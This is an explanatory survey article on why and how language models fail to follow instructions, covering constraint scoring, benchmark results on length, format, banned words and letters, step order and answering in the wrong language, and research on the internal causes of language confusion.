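# Instruction-following failures in language models

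## What counts as failing to follow an instruction

An instruction-following failure is an answer from a language model that doesn't meet a request the user plainly made. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. People now use these models, the best known of which are GPT, Claude and Gemini, as general assistants.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give a simple example of failing to follow an instruction. A user tells the model to translate the English question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but it answers the question instead of translating it.

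A model also fails to follow an instruction when a user pastes in the minutes of a meeting and asks for a list of the decisions, but the model returns a paragraph summing up the meeting. Recent models seldom omit the list when the prompt spells out the format. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists, and sorted the format errors of eight of those models. In ordinary use, between 0% and 4.6% of a model's answers contained no list. With "thinking" switched on, so that the model first works through the question in intermediate text, the highest figure was 9.5%. Lists with the wrong structure were much more common. In ordinary use, 5.9% to 26% of a model's answers had sub-points where the question called for a flat list, or a flat list where it called for sub-points.

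### Requests and constraints

The request is the task the user wants done, such as translating a question or pulling out decisions. A constraint is an explicit condition the answer must meet, such as a language, length, format or required word. A model can do the task and still violate a constraint. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test in which models use software tools to carry out delegated jobs, found that 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the result but violated an instruction. This figure does not estimate how often this happens in normal use, because the test's builders started from tasks that a reference model could already solve and added instructions about behavior, for some tasks until the model failed.

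Constraints also differ in how they can be checked. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) makes the usual distinction between hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint, such as exactly 100 words, three bullet points, or output in JSON format, has a yes-or-no answer that a program called a verifier can find. Soft constraints, such as a particular emotional tone, need judgement, so researchers use human graders or an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answer.

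Papers use the labels "hard" and "soft" differently. *SEIF* (2026) lists word counts and JSON output among its "soft" constraints. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) treats length and keywords as hard but structure as soft, although a program can easily check some kinds of structure. Whether a short program can check a constraint is a more dependable guide than the label a paper gives it.

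A sample prompt from Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, shows how the pieces fit together. The request is a short essay about renewable energy. The four hard constraints are:

- no letter "e" anywhere;
- exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences;
- no word longer than eight characters;
- the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" must all appear.

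The essay cannot use the words "renewable" or "energy", since both contain the banned letter "e". The scoring covers only the four constraints, so an essay on football that met them would pass. In the translation case, by contrast, the model missed the request itself, and a verifier for length or format would not have detected the failure.

### When an answer passes

Call the answer y and the constraints c₁ to cₙ. Let sⱼ(y) be 1 if y meets constraint cⱼ and 0 if it does not. The answer follows the instruction only if

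s₁(y) × s₂(y) × … × sₙ(y) = 1.

A response fails if it breaks even one constraint, because the constraint scores are multiplied together and a broken constraint scores zero. Meeting every constraint is not enough, because the response must also do what the request asked. Near misses get no credit under this rule, so a 48-word response fails if the prompt demanded 50 words. Vasileva records a separate graded score for near misses (about 0.96 in this case) but still marks the constraint as failed.

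In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the same condition in terms of failure, calling an answer unfaithful if it leaves at least one instruction in the query unmet. For example, a user asks when Joe Biden took office as president and which opponent he defeated. An answer that gives the correct date but omits the opponent fails, though they consider this a lesser failure than giving neither. They count each part of the request as an instruction, along with conditions the user only implied, so their definition covers more than explicit constraints. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) applies a rule of the same form to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

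Over a whole set of answers, researchers report two different averages. Suppose four answers to "explain photosynthesis" each face three constraints.

| Answer | Exactly three paragraphs | Under 150 words | Contains "chlorophyll" | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | yes |
| B | met | broken | met | no |
| C | broken | met | met | no |
| D | met | broken | met | no |

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of all constraints that the answers met, counted one by one. Here it is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The all-constraints pass rate is the share of answers that met every one of their constraints, which is 1 out of 4, or 25%. For m answers with n constraints each, where sᵢⱼ records whether answer i met constraint j, the formulas are:

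per-constraint pass rate = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-constraints pass rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

Vasileva calls these the marginal and the strict constraint satisfaction rate. The two rates are equal when each answer has one constraint. When answers have more, the gap depends on how the failures are distributed among them. If answer D had broken all three constraints and the other answers had broken none, the per-constraint rate would still be 75%, and the all-constraints rate would also be 75%. Readers can therefore infer little from a per-constraint rate alone about how many answers a user could have accepted unchanged.

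The per-constraint rate, unlike the all-constraints rate, also depends on how the tester divides up the prompt. For example, "Exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences" could count as one constraint or two.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Models do not start out following instructions. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Huang and colleagues call the result a "completion machine". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, from January 2022, gives a well-known example from GPT-3, an earlier model. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 continued with more prompts of the same kind: explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. This is quite a reasonable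 guess about what comes next on a web page, but it is useless as an answer.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced instruction-following failures to the mismatch between predicting web text and doing what a user says. They further trained GPT-3 in three steps and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on good answers that human contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. In the second, preference training, contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

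Later work often replaces the reward model with verifiers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for instance, adds one to six program-checkable constraints to each training prompt and bases the reward on whether the answer meets them.

After these steps, the model still generates text one token at a time according to learned probabilities. The later training makes it more likely to follow an instruction but does not guarantee that it will.

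### Where researchers file these failures

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from research on hallucination, which usually means plausible output that is false or unfaithful to the input. Whether failing to follow an instruction counts as hallucination is disputed. Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the real world or makes claims that nobody can verify, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with what the user supplied or with the answer's own logic. Under faithfulness they list "instruction inconsistency", where the output departs from the user's directive, which they illustrate with the translation case. Tests also use this classification. HKU Business School's evaluation of models, for example, measures faithfulness hallucination with questions about required keywords and list styles.

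That category combines two different mistakes, which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate in *HAD*. Task type inconsistency means that the model does a different kind of task from the one it was given. In their example, the user asks for the sum of a list of numbers and the model removes the duplicates. Task requirement inconsistency means that the model does the right kind of task but misses a stated requirement, such as format, length, subject or tone. Xu and colleagues connect this second category to the "instruction following failure" of IFEval, an early test built on hard constraints.

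The translation case is clearly a task type error, since the model answered a question it should have translated. The meeting minutes are harder to place, because "list" can mean a task or a format, and the user may well have meant both. Format is one of the listed requirements, so writing a paragraph instead of a list looks like a task requirement error, and that is probably the better default. But Xu and colleagues told their annotators to use that label only when the rest of the output is in order. A paragraph that names every decision meets this condition, and adding line breaks and bullets would fix it. If the paragraph gives only the gist of the meeting and leaves out half the decisions, the model has summarized when the user asked it to extract, and the case for a task type error is strong.

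The categories are also hard to apply automatically. Xu and colleagues trained a model to detect and classify hallucinations, then tested it on errors that GPT-4o inserted into correct answers and human annotators checked. The model's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often its labels are right, was 63 out of 100 for task type errors and 47 for task requirement errors. It correctly labeled only 44% of the requirement errors. The samples were small, at 40 and 102 cases, and the scores do not show whether the model confused the two categories or missed the errors altogether.

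### Inability, refusal and unclear wording

A model sometimes breaks a constraint because it is unable to meet it, rather than because it ignored it. When Vasileva gave 15 models a single constraint at a time, they produced a bullet list 99% of the time, but a sentence that correctly stated its own word count only 22% of the time. Inability therefore probably explains a miscount by one of these models, but probably not a missing bullet list. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no answer can satisfy, including one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Under the formal condition, every answer to such a prompt counts as a failure, even though the prompt is at fault.

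When a model can't do a task, it can also break constraints that it normally meets. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models were told to count items and reply with only a single integer. Of 45,287 responses, 3,887 (8.6%) broke that format, mostly on inputs too long for the model to count correctly. Models often broke it by starting to count step by step in the answer. Some replies were blank, partly because models used up their output allowance on reasoning. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, labels answers cut off in this way separately. It also separates format errors, such as replying "A or C" to a multiple-choice question, from mistakes about the image.

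Similarly, some refusals count as failures and others don't. Huang and colleagues exclude departures from an instruction that serve safety guidelines, and count only unintentional departures on non-malicious requests. *Diagnosing with Insights* counts a refusal as a violation when the model had no valid reason for it. Under either definition, a model can decline to help with a weapon without failing to follow instructions. Refusing to translate a harmless question is a failure under at least the second definition.

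Unclear wording causes the most disagreement about what counts as a failure. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against models' habits, includes a prompt asking for a detailed travel plan that is not in "a list or segmented form". Claude 4 Opus wrote prose in separate paragraphs, and the graders failed it. A user who only wanted to avoid bullets and headings might have been happy with that response. In a clearer case from the same test, the user told the model to stop summarizing and repeat the text with three emojis added, but the model kept summarizing.

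The wrongly formatted lists that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran counted fall between these two. Their prompt described a flat format for simple questions and a nested one for complex questions, and left the model to decide which kind each question was. In some of those errors, the model probably misjudged the question and would have produced the right list if the prompt had told it which format to use.

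## The kinds of instruction that models break

Models break some kinds of instruction far more often than others. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how often models break 21 constraints that a business might attach to a piece of writing. They asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos, and attached between one and 20 constraints to each of 4,000 prompts. Programs checked the constraints on format, vocabulary and sentences, and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the rest.

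| Constraint | Worst model's pass rate | Best model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Have a clear purpose | 99% | 100% |
| Keep to a given tone | 99% | 100% |
| Respond in JSON | 97% | 100% |
| Use given keywords | 88% | 99% |
| Support every claim | 78% | 93% |
| Avoid given keywords | 75% | 100% |
| Avoid superlatives without a source | 66% | 79% |
| Keep paragraphs to 2–4 sentences | 62% | 91% |
| Keep the body to 2–3 paragraphs | 57% | 99% |
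| Hit a set readability score | 42% | 81% |
| Put the body into lists, using only dashes | 7% | 99% |

Every model met the broadest constraints, such as having a clear purpose, almost every time. These rates probably overstate how well the models did, because the judge marked each answer out of ten and a 5, which the marking scale described as "neutral", was enough to pass. The readability score and the ban on unsupported superlatives were hard for every model. Most of the other difficult constraints were hard for some models and easy for others.

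The tests ran in November 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. The rates average over short and long lists of constraints, so a model given only one constraint would probably do better.

### Kind of output

Few studies directly measure how often a model produces the wrong kind of output, such as a paragraph about a meeting instead of a list of the decisions. The best available figure is Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's rate of at most 4.6% for missing lists in ordinary use. Comparable rates are hard to find for models that list when they should summarize, or that answer a question they should translate. This may be partly because it is harder for a program to tell a summary from an extract than to detect bullets.

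The dash-list constraint produced nearly the same failure. The two Llama models passed 97% and 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42%, Qwen3 8B 34% and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7%. The program passed an answer if at least half of its lines began with a dash, so a list with asterisks for bullets would fail, and so would a short list inside a long email. Some of the 93% of DeepSeek-R1's answers that failed may therefore have contained lists.

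Models rarely fail to produce a list when the prompt has no other constraints. In Vasileva's tests, which used newer models, the pass rate for bullet lists was 99% when the list was the only constraint and averaged 67% across prompts with one to 12 constraints.

### Format and structure

Suppose a prompt asks for a phone's details as an object in JSON, a format that software can read. A typical wrong answer puts "Here is the JSON you asked for" before a correct object. A person would barely notice, but the software would probably crash or reject the input.

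All seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested had pass rates of at least 97% for JSON. But the grading program gave partial credit for output with small syntax errors, and half credit was enough to pass, so the share of answers that software could have used without correction may be lower. Other formats are also fairly easy in isolation. The models Vasileva tested produced a correct table 94% of the time and correct code blocks 91% of the time.

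The models Vasileva tested also complied essentially every time when "write exactly three paragraphs" was the only constraint. Across all prompts, which had up to 12 constraints, they produced the required number of paragraphs only 40% of the time and the required number of sentences 54% of the time.

The definition of a paragraph also affects the results. Purpura and colleagues split the text at line breaks, so a heading, greeting or sign-off on its own line would count as a paragraph. An email with "Hi Sam," at the top, three paragraphs of text and "Best wishes" at the bottom has five paragraphs by that rule, though most users would count three. Some of the failures on this constraint may come from this difference in counting.

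### Length

A model asked to explain photosynthesis in exactly 100 words may give a good explanation in 108. How likely a model is to fail depends on whether the length is a maximum, a minimum or an exact target. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on all three, using 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. Each task was set at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese).

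For exact targets, they first worked out how far off the answer was, as a share of the target:

deviation = (actual length − target length) / target length

They then turned the deviation into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if the answer is too long or exactly right

An answer that is 10% too long scores about 82, and one that is 10% too short scores about 61. Zhang and colleagues penalized short answers more because a user can cut extra text but can't easily supply what is missing. They scored upper and lower limits in a similar way.

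| Model | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |

Upper limits on length were the easiest for the 26 models, since any answer short enough passes. Lower limits were harder because the model has to keep writing. On exact length targets, 23 of the models scored below 60.

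Newer models still miss exact word counts on the first attempt. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models 480 requests, each with a target between 10 and 500 words and three to five required words or phrases. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 5.2% of its first drafts, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 7.3%. Some drafts may have failed because a required word was missing, but models usually include required words easily, so most of the failures were probably due to the word count.

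Models struggle to hit an exact word count largely because of how they write. Tokens don't match words one for one, and the model has no separate word counter, so it has to estimate the count from the text so far. It also can't change a token once it has written it. To end a complete sentence on word 100, it has to plan the ending in advance, with an accurate estimate of the current count. An error of three words makes the model miss an exact target, but it doesn't matter for an upper limit if the model stops well short of it.

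Some evidence suggests that poor estimates of length are part of the problem. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared three small models' estimates of their output length with the real length, and the errors grew as the texts got longer. The Qwen3 model that estimated better also tended to hit its targets better. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a word count, GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when the real length was different. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which covers reading passages for English learners, describes models' errors on numeric targets as systematic rather than random, as they would be if the models' estimates were biased.

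A model can't revise text it has already output, but it can write a draft before the final answer and correct that. Zhang and colleagues found in the intermediate text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode that the model drafted an answer, counted the words and rewrote the draft if the count was off. This helped somewhat with short length targets but didn't work for long ones.

Jiang and colleagues used a program to count for the model. After each draft, it reported the exact word count, how many words to add or remove, and any required words that were missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 5.2% to 32.4% after one revision and 99.6% after eight. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The best models can therefore hit an exact length when a program counts for them, but they usually need several attempts, which suggests that they also have trouble adding or removing an exact number of words.

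Weaker models often failed even with a correct count. Qwen3.7 Plus reached only 43.0% after eight revisions, and GLM-4 9B only 10.4%. In 85% of all failed exact-length runs, the model resubmitted an earlier draft unchanged at least once.

Very long targets cause a different failure. A model asked for an 8,000-word story may end the plot early or reply that it can't write that much. Zhang and colleagues found that such evasions became much more common above 4,096 words and averaged more than 10% of answers at 8,192. No model consistently scored above 40 on exact targets of 4,096 words or more. Scores also fell markedly for 21 of the 26 models as the text they had to continue got longer.

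### Required words

A model can keep the meaning of a required phrase and still break the instruction to include it. For example, a bank asks for a credit card advertisement that includes "cashback", "rewards" and "no annual fee", and the model writes "no yearly fee" in place of the last phrase.

Instructions to include particular words are among the easier kinds to follow. Vasileva's models included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 80% of the time across all prompts. The seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested scored between 88% and 99%, but an answer passed if it contained at least half of the keywords, so the advertisement above would have passed.

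The task becomes much harder when the word has to appear in a particular place, such as the seventh word or the end of the second sentence. Jiang and colleagues used 480 prompts. Three quarters had a condition like this, usually with a required word or sentence count, and the rest only required certain words to appear. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 71.9% of these prompts on its first draft and Claude Opus 5 passed 52.9%. To put a word in a fixed position, the model again has to count, which probably explains much of the drop.

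### Forbidden words and letters

Instructions to avoid a word are also fairly easy to follow. A prompt might ask for a meditation app announcement that doesn't use the word "sleep", and a typical failure mentions "sleep stories" in the list of features. The models Vasileva tested avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% across all prompts. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never failed, while Llama 3.3 70B failed 19% of the time and Mixtral 25%.

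Forbidden letters are much harder to avoid. Even with no other constraint, Vasileva's models avoided a banned letter only 47% of the time. A model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it has to have learned which letters each token contains. Models also do badly on other tasks that depend on letters. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) tested 256 models on 20 prompts. The models passed 12.0% of the tests that involved manipulating strings of letters, compared with 57.8% of the tests on converting formats.

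Vasileva found that 71% of the letter violations came in the first fifth of the answer, and concluded that models use the forbidden letter almost at once or not at all. But the banned letters were fairly common, ranking fifth to fifteenth by frequency in English. In an answer of a few hundred letters, such a letter would normally turn up early if the model made no effort to avoid it. The early violations therefore don't show whether the models tried to avoid the letter and failed, or never really tried.

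A user can also forbid a kind of claim instead of a word. Purpura and colleagues told models to avoid superlatives such as "best" or "greatest" unless they could cite a source. Every model failed between 21% and 34% of the time. The request may be partly responsible, since it was often for a marketing email, and those tend to contain claims like "the best sound you'll ever hear". A list of banned words wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the constraint allows superlatives that have evidence behind them, so the model has to judge each case.

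### Order of steps

Some instructions specify the order of steps. A company might tell a support assistant to ask for a customer's name, then the order number, then the delivery address, with one question per message. A typical failure is to ask for two at once or to skip one. *FireBench* (2026) includes a test in which the assistant has to collect 10 to 15 pieces of information in strict order.

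*RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) isolated the effect of order by keeping the questions the same and changing only the order in which the model had to answer them. The researchers rewrote clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as ordinary questions and put between 10 and 300 of them into one prompt. Each question ended with an instruction naming the next one to answer. In the sequential version, question 1 led to question 2, and so on. In the jumping version, the model had to skip ahead by a fixed number each time, wrapping around at the end. With ten questions and a jump of three, the order would be 1, 4, 7, 10, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8. The model had to output only its answers, in the order it reached them.

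All six models did far worse when they had to jump:

| Model | Questions asked singly | In sequence | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |

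*Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (Reicin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University that extends the work, reports that jumping lowered accuracy by up to 72% (in percentage points) compared with asking the questions one at a time. The instruct version of Qwen3-30B had the largest drop. About half of its loss appeared when the questions were put in one prompt in their normal order, and jumping accounted for the other half.

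The scores also understate the models' knowledge. Jaffe and colleagues compared each answer with the one expected at that point in the list. If a model skips question 5 but answers the rest correctly, every later answer is in the wrong place and counts as wrong. Depending on the model, between 33% and 60% of the answers marked wrong were correct answers to a different question in the same prompt. In the jumping version, nearly all the correct answers came within the first 20 or so steps. After that, models tended to lose their place, go back to questions they had already answered or stop early.

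Reicin then tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to write out its route before answering. The best prompts raised the share of questions that models attempted from about 21% to about 90%, but accuracy rose only from about 2% to about 22%. Models that worked out the route themselves did about 17% better than models that were given the same kind of route.

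These results come from open models given prompts with 155 questions on average. They provide little evidence about whether a leading model can follow a ten-step recipe, which is closer to what most users want.

### Tone and audience

Models almost always follow instructions about tone, at least by the usual measures. Purpura and colleagues asked for tones such as "formal and authoritative" or "empathetic and apologetic", and every model passed more than 99% of the time. But the pass mark was lenient, because an answer only had to avoid leaning away from the requested tone. A typical failure, such as an apology that turns into a cheerful sales pitch halfway through, might still have passed.

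Writing for a particular audience looks harder when researchers attach a number to it. Purpura and colleagues told models to aim for a Flesch Reading Ease score of 70 to 80, which is fairly easy English. The standard formula is:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Pass rates ran from 42% for DeepSeek-R1 8B to 81% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60%. No single word choice can satisfy this constraint, because the score depends on averages over the whole text. A model can write short sentences and still fail because of long words like "notification" and "subscription", which are almost unavoidable for some of the products.

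The two results may reflect the same weakness, measured with different strictness. Someone who asks for an explanation a ten-year-old could follow will probably get a friendly tone, but may also get words a child that age doesn't know. A judge who asks whether the answer sounds suitable for children could easily miss those words.

### "Do only this" limits

Many prompts limit the answer to a single item, as in "Pick the correct option. Respond with only the letter." A typical violation is "The correct answer is B, because…". *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tests this kind of instruction with multiple-choice questions, using the same options each time but labeling them with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, models told to answer with a single integer broke that limit 8.6% of the time.

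Vasileva's tests also required models to put their final answer between two tags so that the verifiers would score only that part. Twelve of the 15 models did so at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 73% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%. Vasileva attributes the low rates to models including their working in the answer. When the tags were missing, the verifiers scored the whole response, so a model that left them out could also fail on word counts and banned letters. This may explain some of the three models' low scores.

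### Decisions made once and conditions tracked to the end

Vasileva's figures suggest a rough division between constraints a model can meet with one decision and constraints it has to track as it writes.

| Constraint | Pass rate as the only constraint | Average pass rate with 1 to 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
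| Use a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

A model can start using JSON, a list or a formal tone in its first few tokens, and the text already written then makes it likely to continue the same way. A required word can be included at any one suitable point. Paragraph counts, sentence counts, exact lengths and long sequences of steps are harder to follow because the model has to track its progress as it writes. For example, a model asked for three paragraphs can write three good ones and still fail by adding a fourth.

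The division isn't perfect. Models followed a ban on a word better than any other instruction in the table, although the ban applies until the last sentence and so might seem to need tracking. This is probably because the model only has to avoid one word at each point and doesn't need to keep track of its progress. Counting seems to cause more trouble than how long a constraint applies.

Banned letters are another exception to the division. Models are bad at avoiding them even when the prompt has no other constraint. The pass rate was 47% on those prompts and 51% across all prompts, so extra constraints can't be the main cause of the failures.

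## Answering in the wrong language

A model can slip into the wrong language at any token, not only at the start of its answer. A model that starts in Arabic usually continues in Arabic, but if it slips into another language, it tends to continue in that language instead.

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call output in an unwanted language "language confusion" and describe it at three levels. Suppose a user asks in Arabic how to repot a houseplant. The model might:

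- write the whole answer in English;
- write one line in Arabic and the next in English;
- write in Arabic but use the English word "soil" in place of تربة.

Foreign words aren't always mistakes. Japanese writers often use the abbreviation "AI", for example, so a Japanese answer can contain it too.

Users can state the language they want, for example by ending an English prompt with "Reply in Hindi", or leave it implied. Almost everyone who asks a question in Hindi expects an answer in Hindi, even if they don't explicitly ask for one.

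### How often it happens

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark to test both cases. It has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, which the model should answer in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 English prompts, which it should answer in whichever of 14 other languages the prompt names. One of the English prompts is a request for a Korean essay of at least 500 words in favor of regulating AI.

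The benchmark uses a program called fastText to identify the language of each line longer than four words. fastText is unreliable on single words, so the benchmark uses simpler checks for those. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it looks for English dictionary words. In languages with the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French answer.

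The two main scores are:

line-level pass rate = (answers with every line in the right language) / (all answers)

word-level pass rate = (answers with every line and every word in the right language) / (answers with every line in the right language)

The word-level pass rate is calculated only over answers that have no line in the wrong language, so it can be high even for a model that rarely uses the right language. For example, if 20 of 100 answers contain a line in the wrong language and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray word from another language, the line-level pass rate is 80% and the word-level pass rate is 95%, but only 76 answers are entirely in the right language.

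These are some of the line-level pass rates from 2024:

| Model | Language implied by the prompt | Language named in an English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% |

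Llama 3 70B answered none of the Korean questions in Korean, while its successor, Llama 3.1, answered all of them in Korean. The Command models also did well, but they are made by Cohere, where Marchisio and colleagues work.

Every model in the table did worse when the prompt named the language than when the prompt only implied it. A prompt that names the language is otherwise in English, so the model has to override that cue. The wording matters too. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction stood alone, as in "Respond in French", and 69% when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

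Complicated requests also caused more failures. GPT-4o passed about 97% of the simpler English prompts but 82% of a set of long, multi-part ones. Marchisio and colleagues sorted the long prompts by length and found no clear pattern in the pass rates, so length didn't explain the difference. Some of the failures may be defensible. In one prompt, the model has to extract the statistical techniques mentioned in an English text and reply in Turkish, and it could reasonably leave some of the names in English.

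Scores changed little over the following year. On the same English prompts, *Command A* (2025), a Cohere report, gives line-level rates of 91.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 91.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, 90.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 75.9% for Mistral Large 2. GPT-4o scored 88.9%, compared with 92.4% in the earlier test, so gaps of three or four points between models may not reflect real differences.

Benchmark scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, but a related test suggests that they rarely write a whole answer in the wrong language. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, almost always used the right language when the prompt named it. They classified each answer by the language of most of its sentences, so an answer could pass with stray words or even a few lines in another language.

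Pass rates depend heavily on whether a test counts English words as errors. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models on the benchmark's English prompts, requesting answers in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. They found that 93.7% of answers passed when English words were allowed, but 43.9% passed when any English word counted as an error. Many of those English words were probably technical terms and abbreviations that a reader would accept, so the true pass rate is likely to be much closer to 93.7%.

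### Where the wrong language comes from

Training the early Llama models to be assistants apparently also taught them to answer in English when the question was in another language. Marchisio and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on questions in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The pretrained version produced 98.5% of its outputs in the right language, compared with 6.0% for the version tuned to follow instructions. For Llama 3 70B, the rates were 94.7% and 12.1%.

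Marchisio and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning the pretrained version of Command R. Supervised fine-tuning on English examples alone lowered its line-level rate on implied-language prompts from 86.2% to 77.8%. When just 10% of the examples were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

English-heavy training makes a switch more likely. The switch happens at a particular token, which Marchisio and colleagues call the confusion point. The software that runs a model usually picks the next token at random from the "nucleus", the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 75%. If an English token is in that set, the software may pick it.

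Marchisio and colleagues looked at 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine confusion points in five of them. The nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average at those points and 1.61 elsewhere. They also measured the model's uncertainty with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. H is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. H averaged 1.23 at the confusion points and 0.36 elsewhere. In one case the English word "called" was only the third most likely option, with a probability of 22%. Nine points is a small sample, but it suggests that some switches happen by chance when the model has several good options.

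Other switches happen because the model ranks a wrong-language token highest. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on text chosen to trigger confusion. When a wrong-language token was among the candidates, it was the most likely token 56.7% of the time. Always picking the most likely token would not have helped in those cases. But a token in the right language was among the three most likely 99.3% of the time.

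A single token can decide the language of the rest of the answer. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) showed this with Llama 3 8B in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*. Whenever the model switched language, they replaced the first wrong token with the one a multilingual version of the same model would have produced. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version itself reached 96.8%, so many of the corrected answers must have switched language again later.

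### What happens inside the model

Nie and colleagues then looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B, using a tool called TunedLens on prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. A model processes text through a series of layers, and TunedLens translates the state of each layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

In the early and middle layers, most of the top ten predictions were English, whatever the language of the prompt. Tokens in the user's language overtook the English ones in the last few layers when the model answered correctly, but not just before it switched to the wrong language. The model seems to form its answer in a largely English representation and convert it to the user's language at the end, and language confusion occurs when that conversion fails.

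The researchers next measured how much individual neurons contributed to the wrong token. A neuron here is a small unit that adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, more strongly or weakly depending on the input. Its importance for a token w is:

importance = log p(w with the neuron) − log p(w without the neuron)

The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. Switching off the 100 that appeared most often had no effect, probably because many of them have general functions. Nie and colleagues instead compared the model with its multilingual version and switched off the 100 neurons whose importance had dropped most. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. Accuracy on a test of language understanding fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%.

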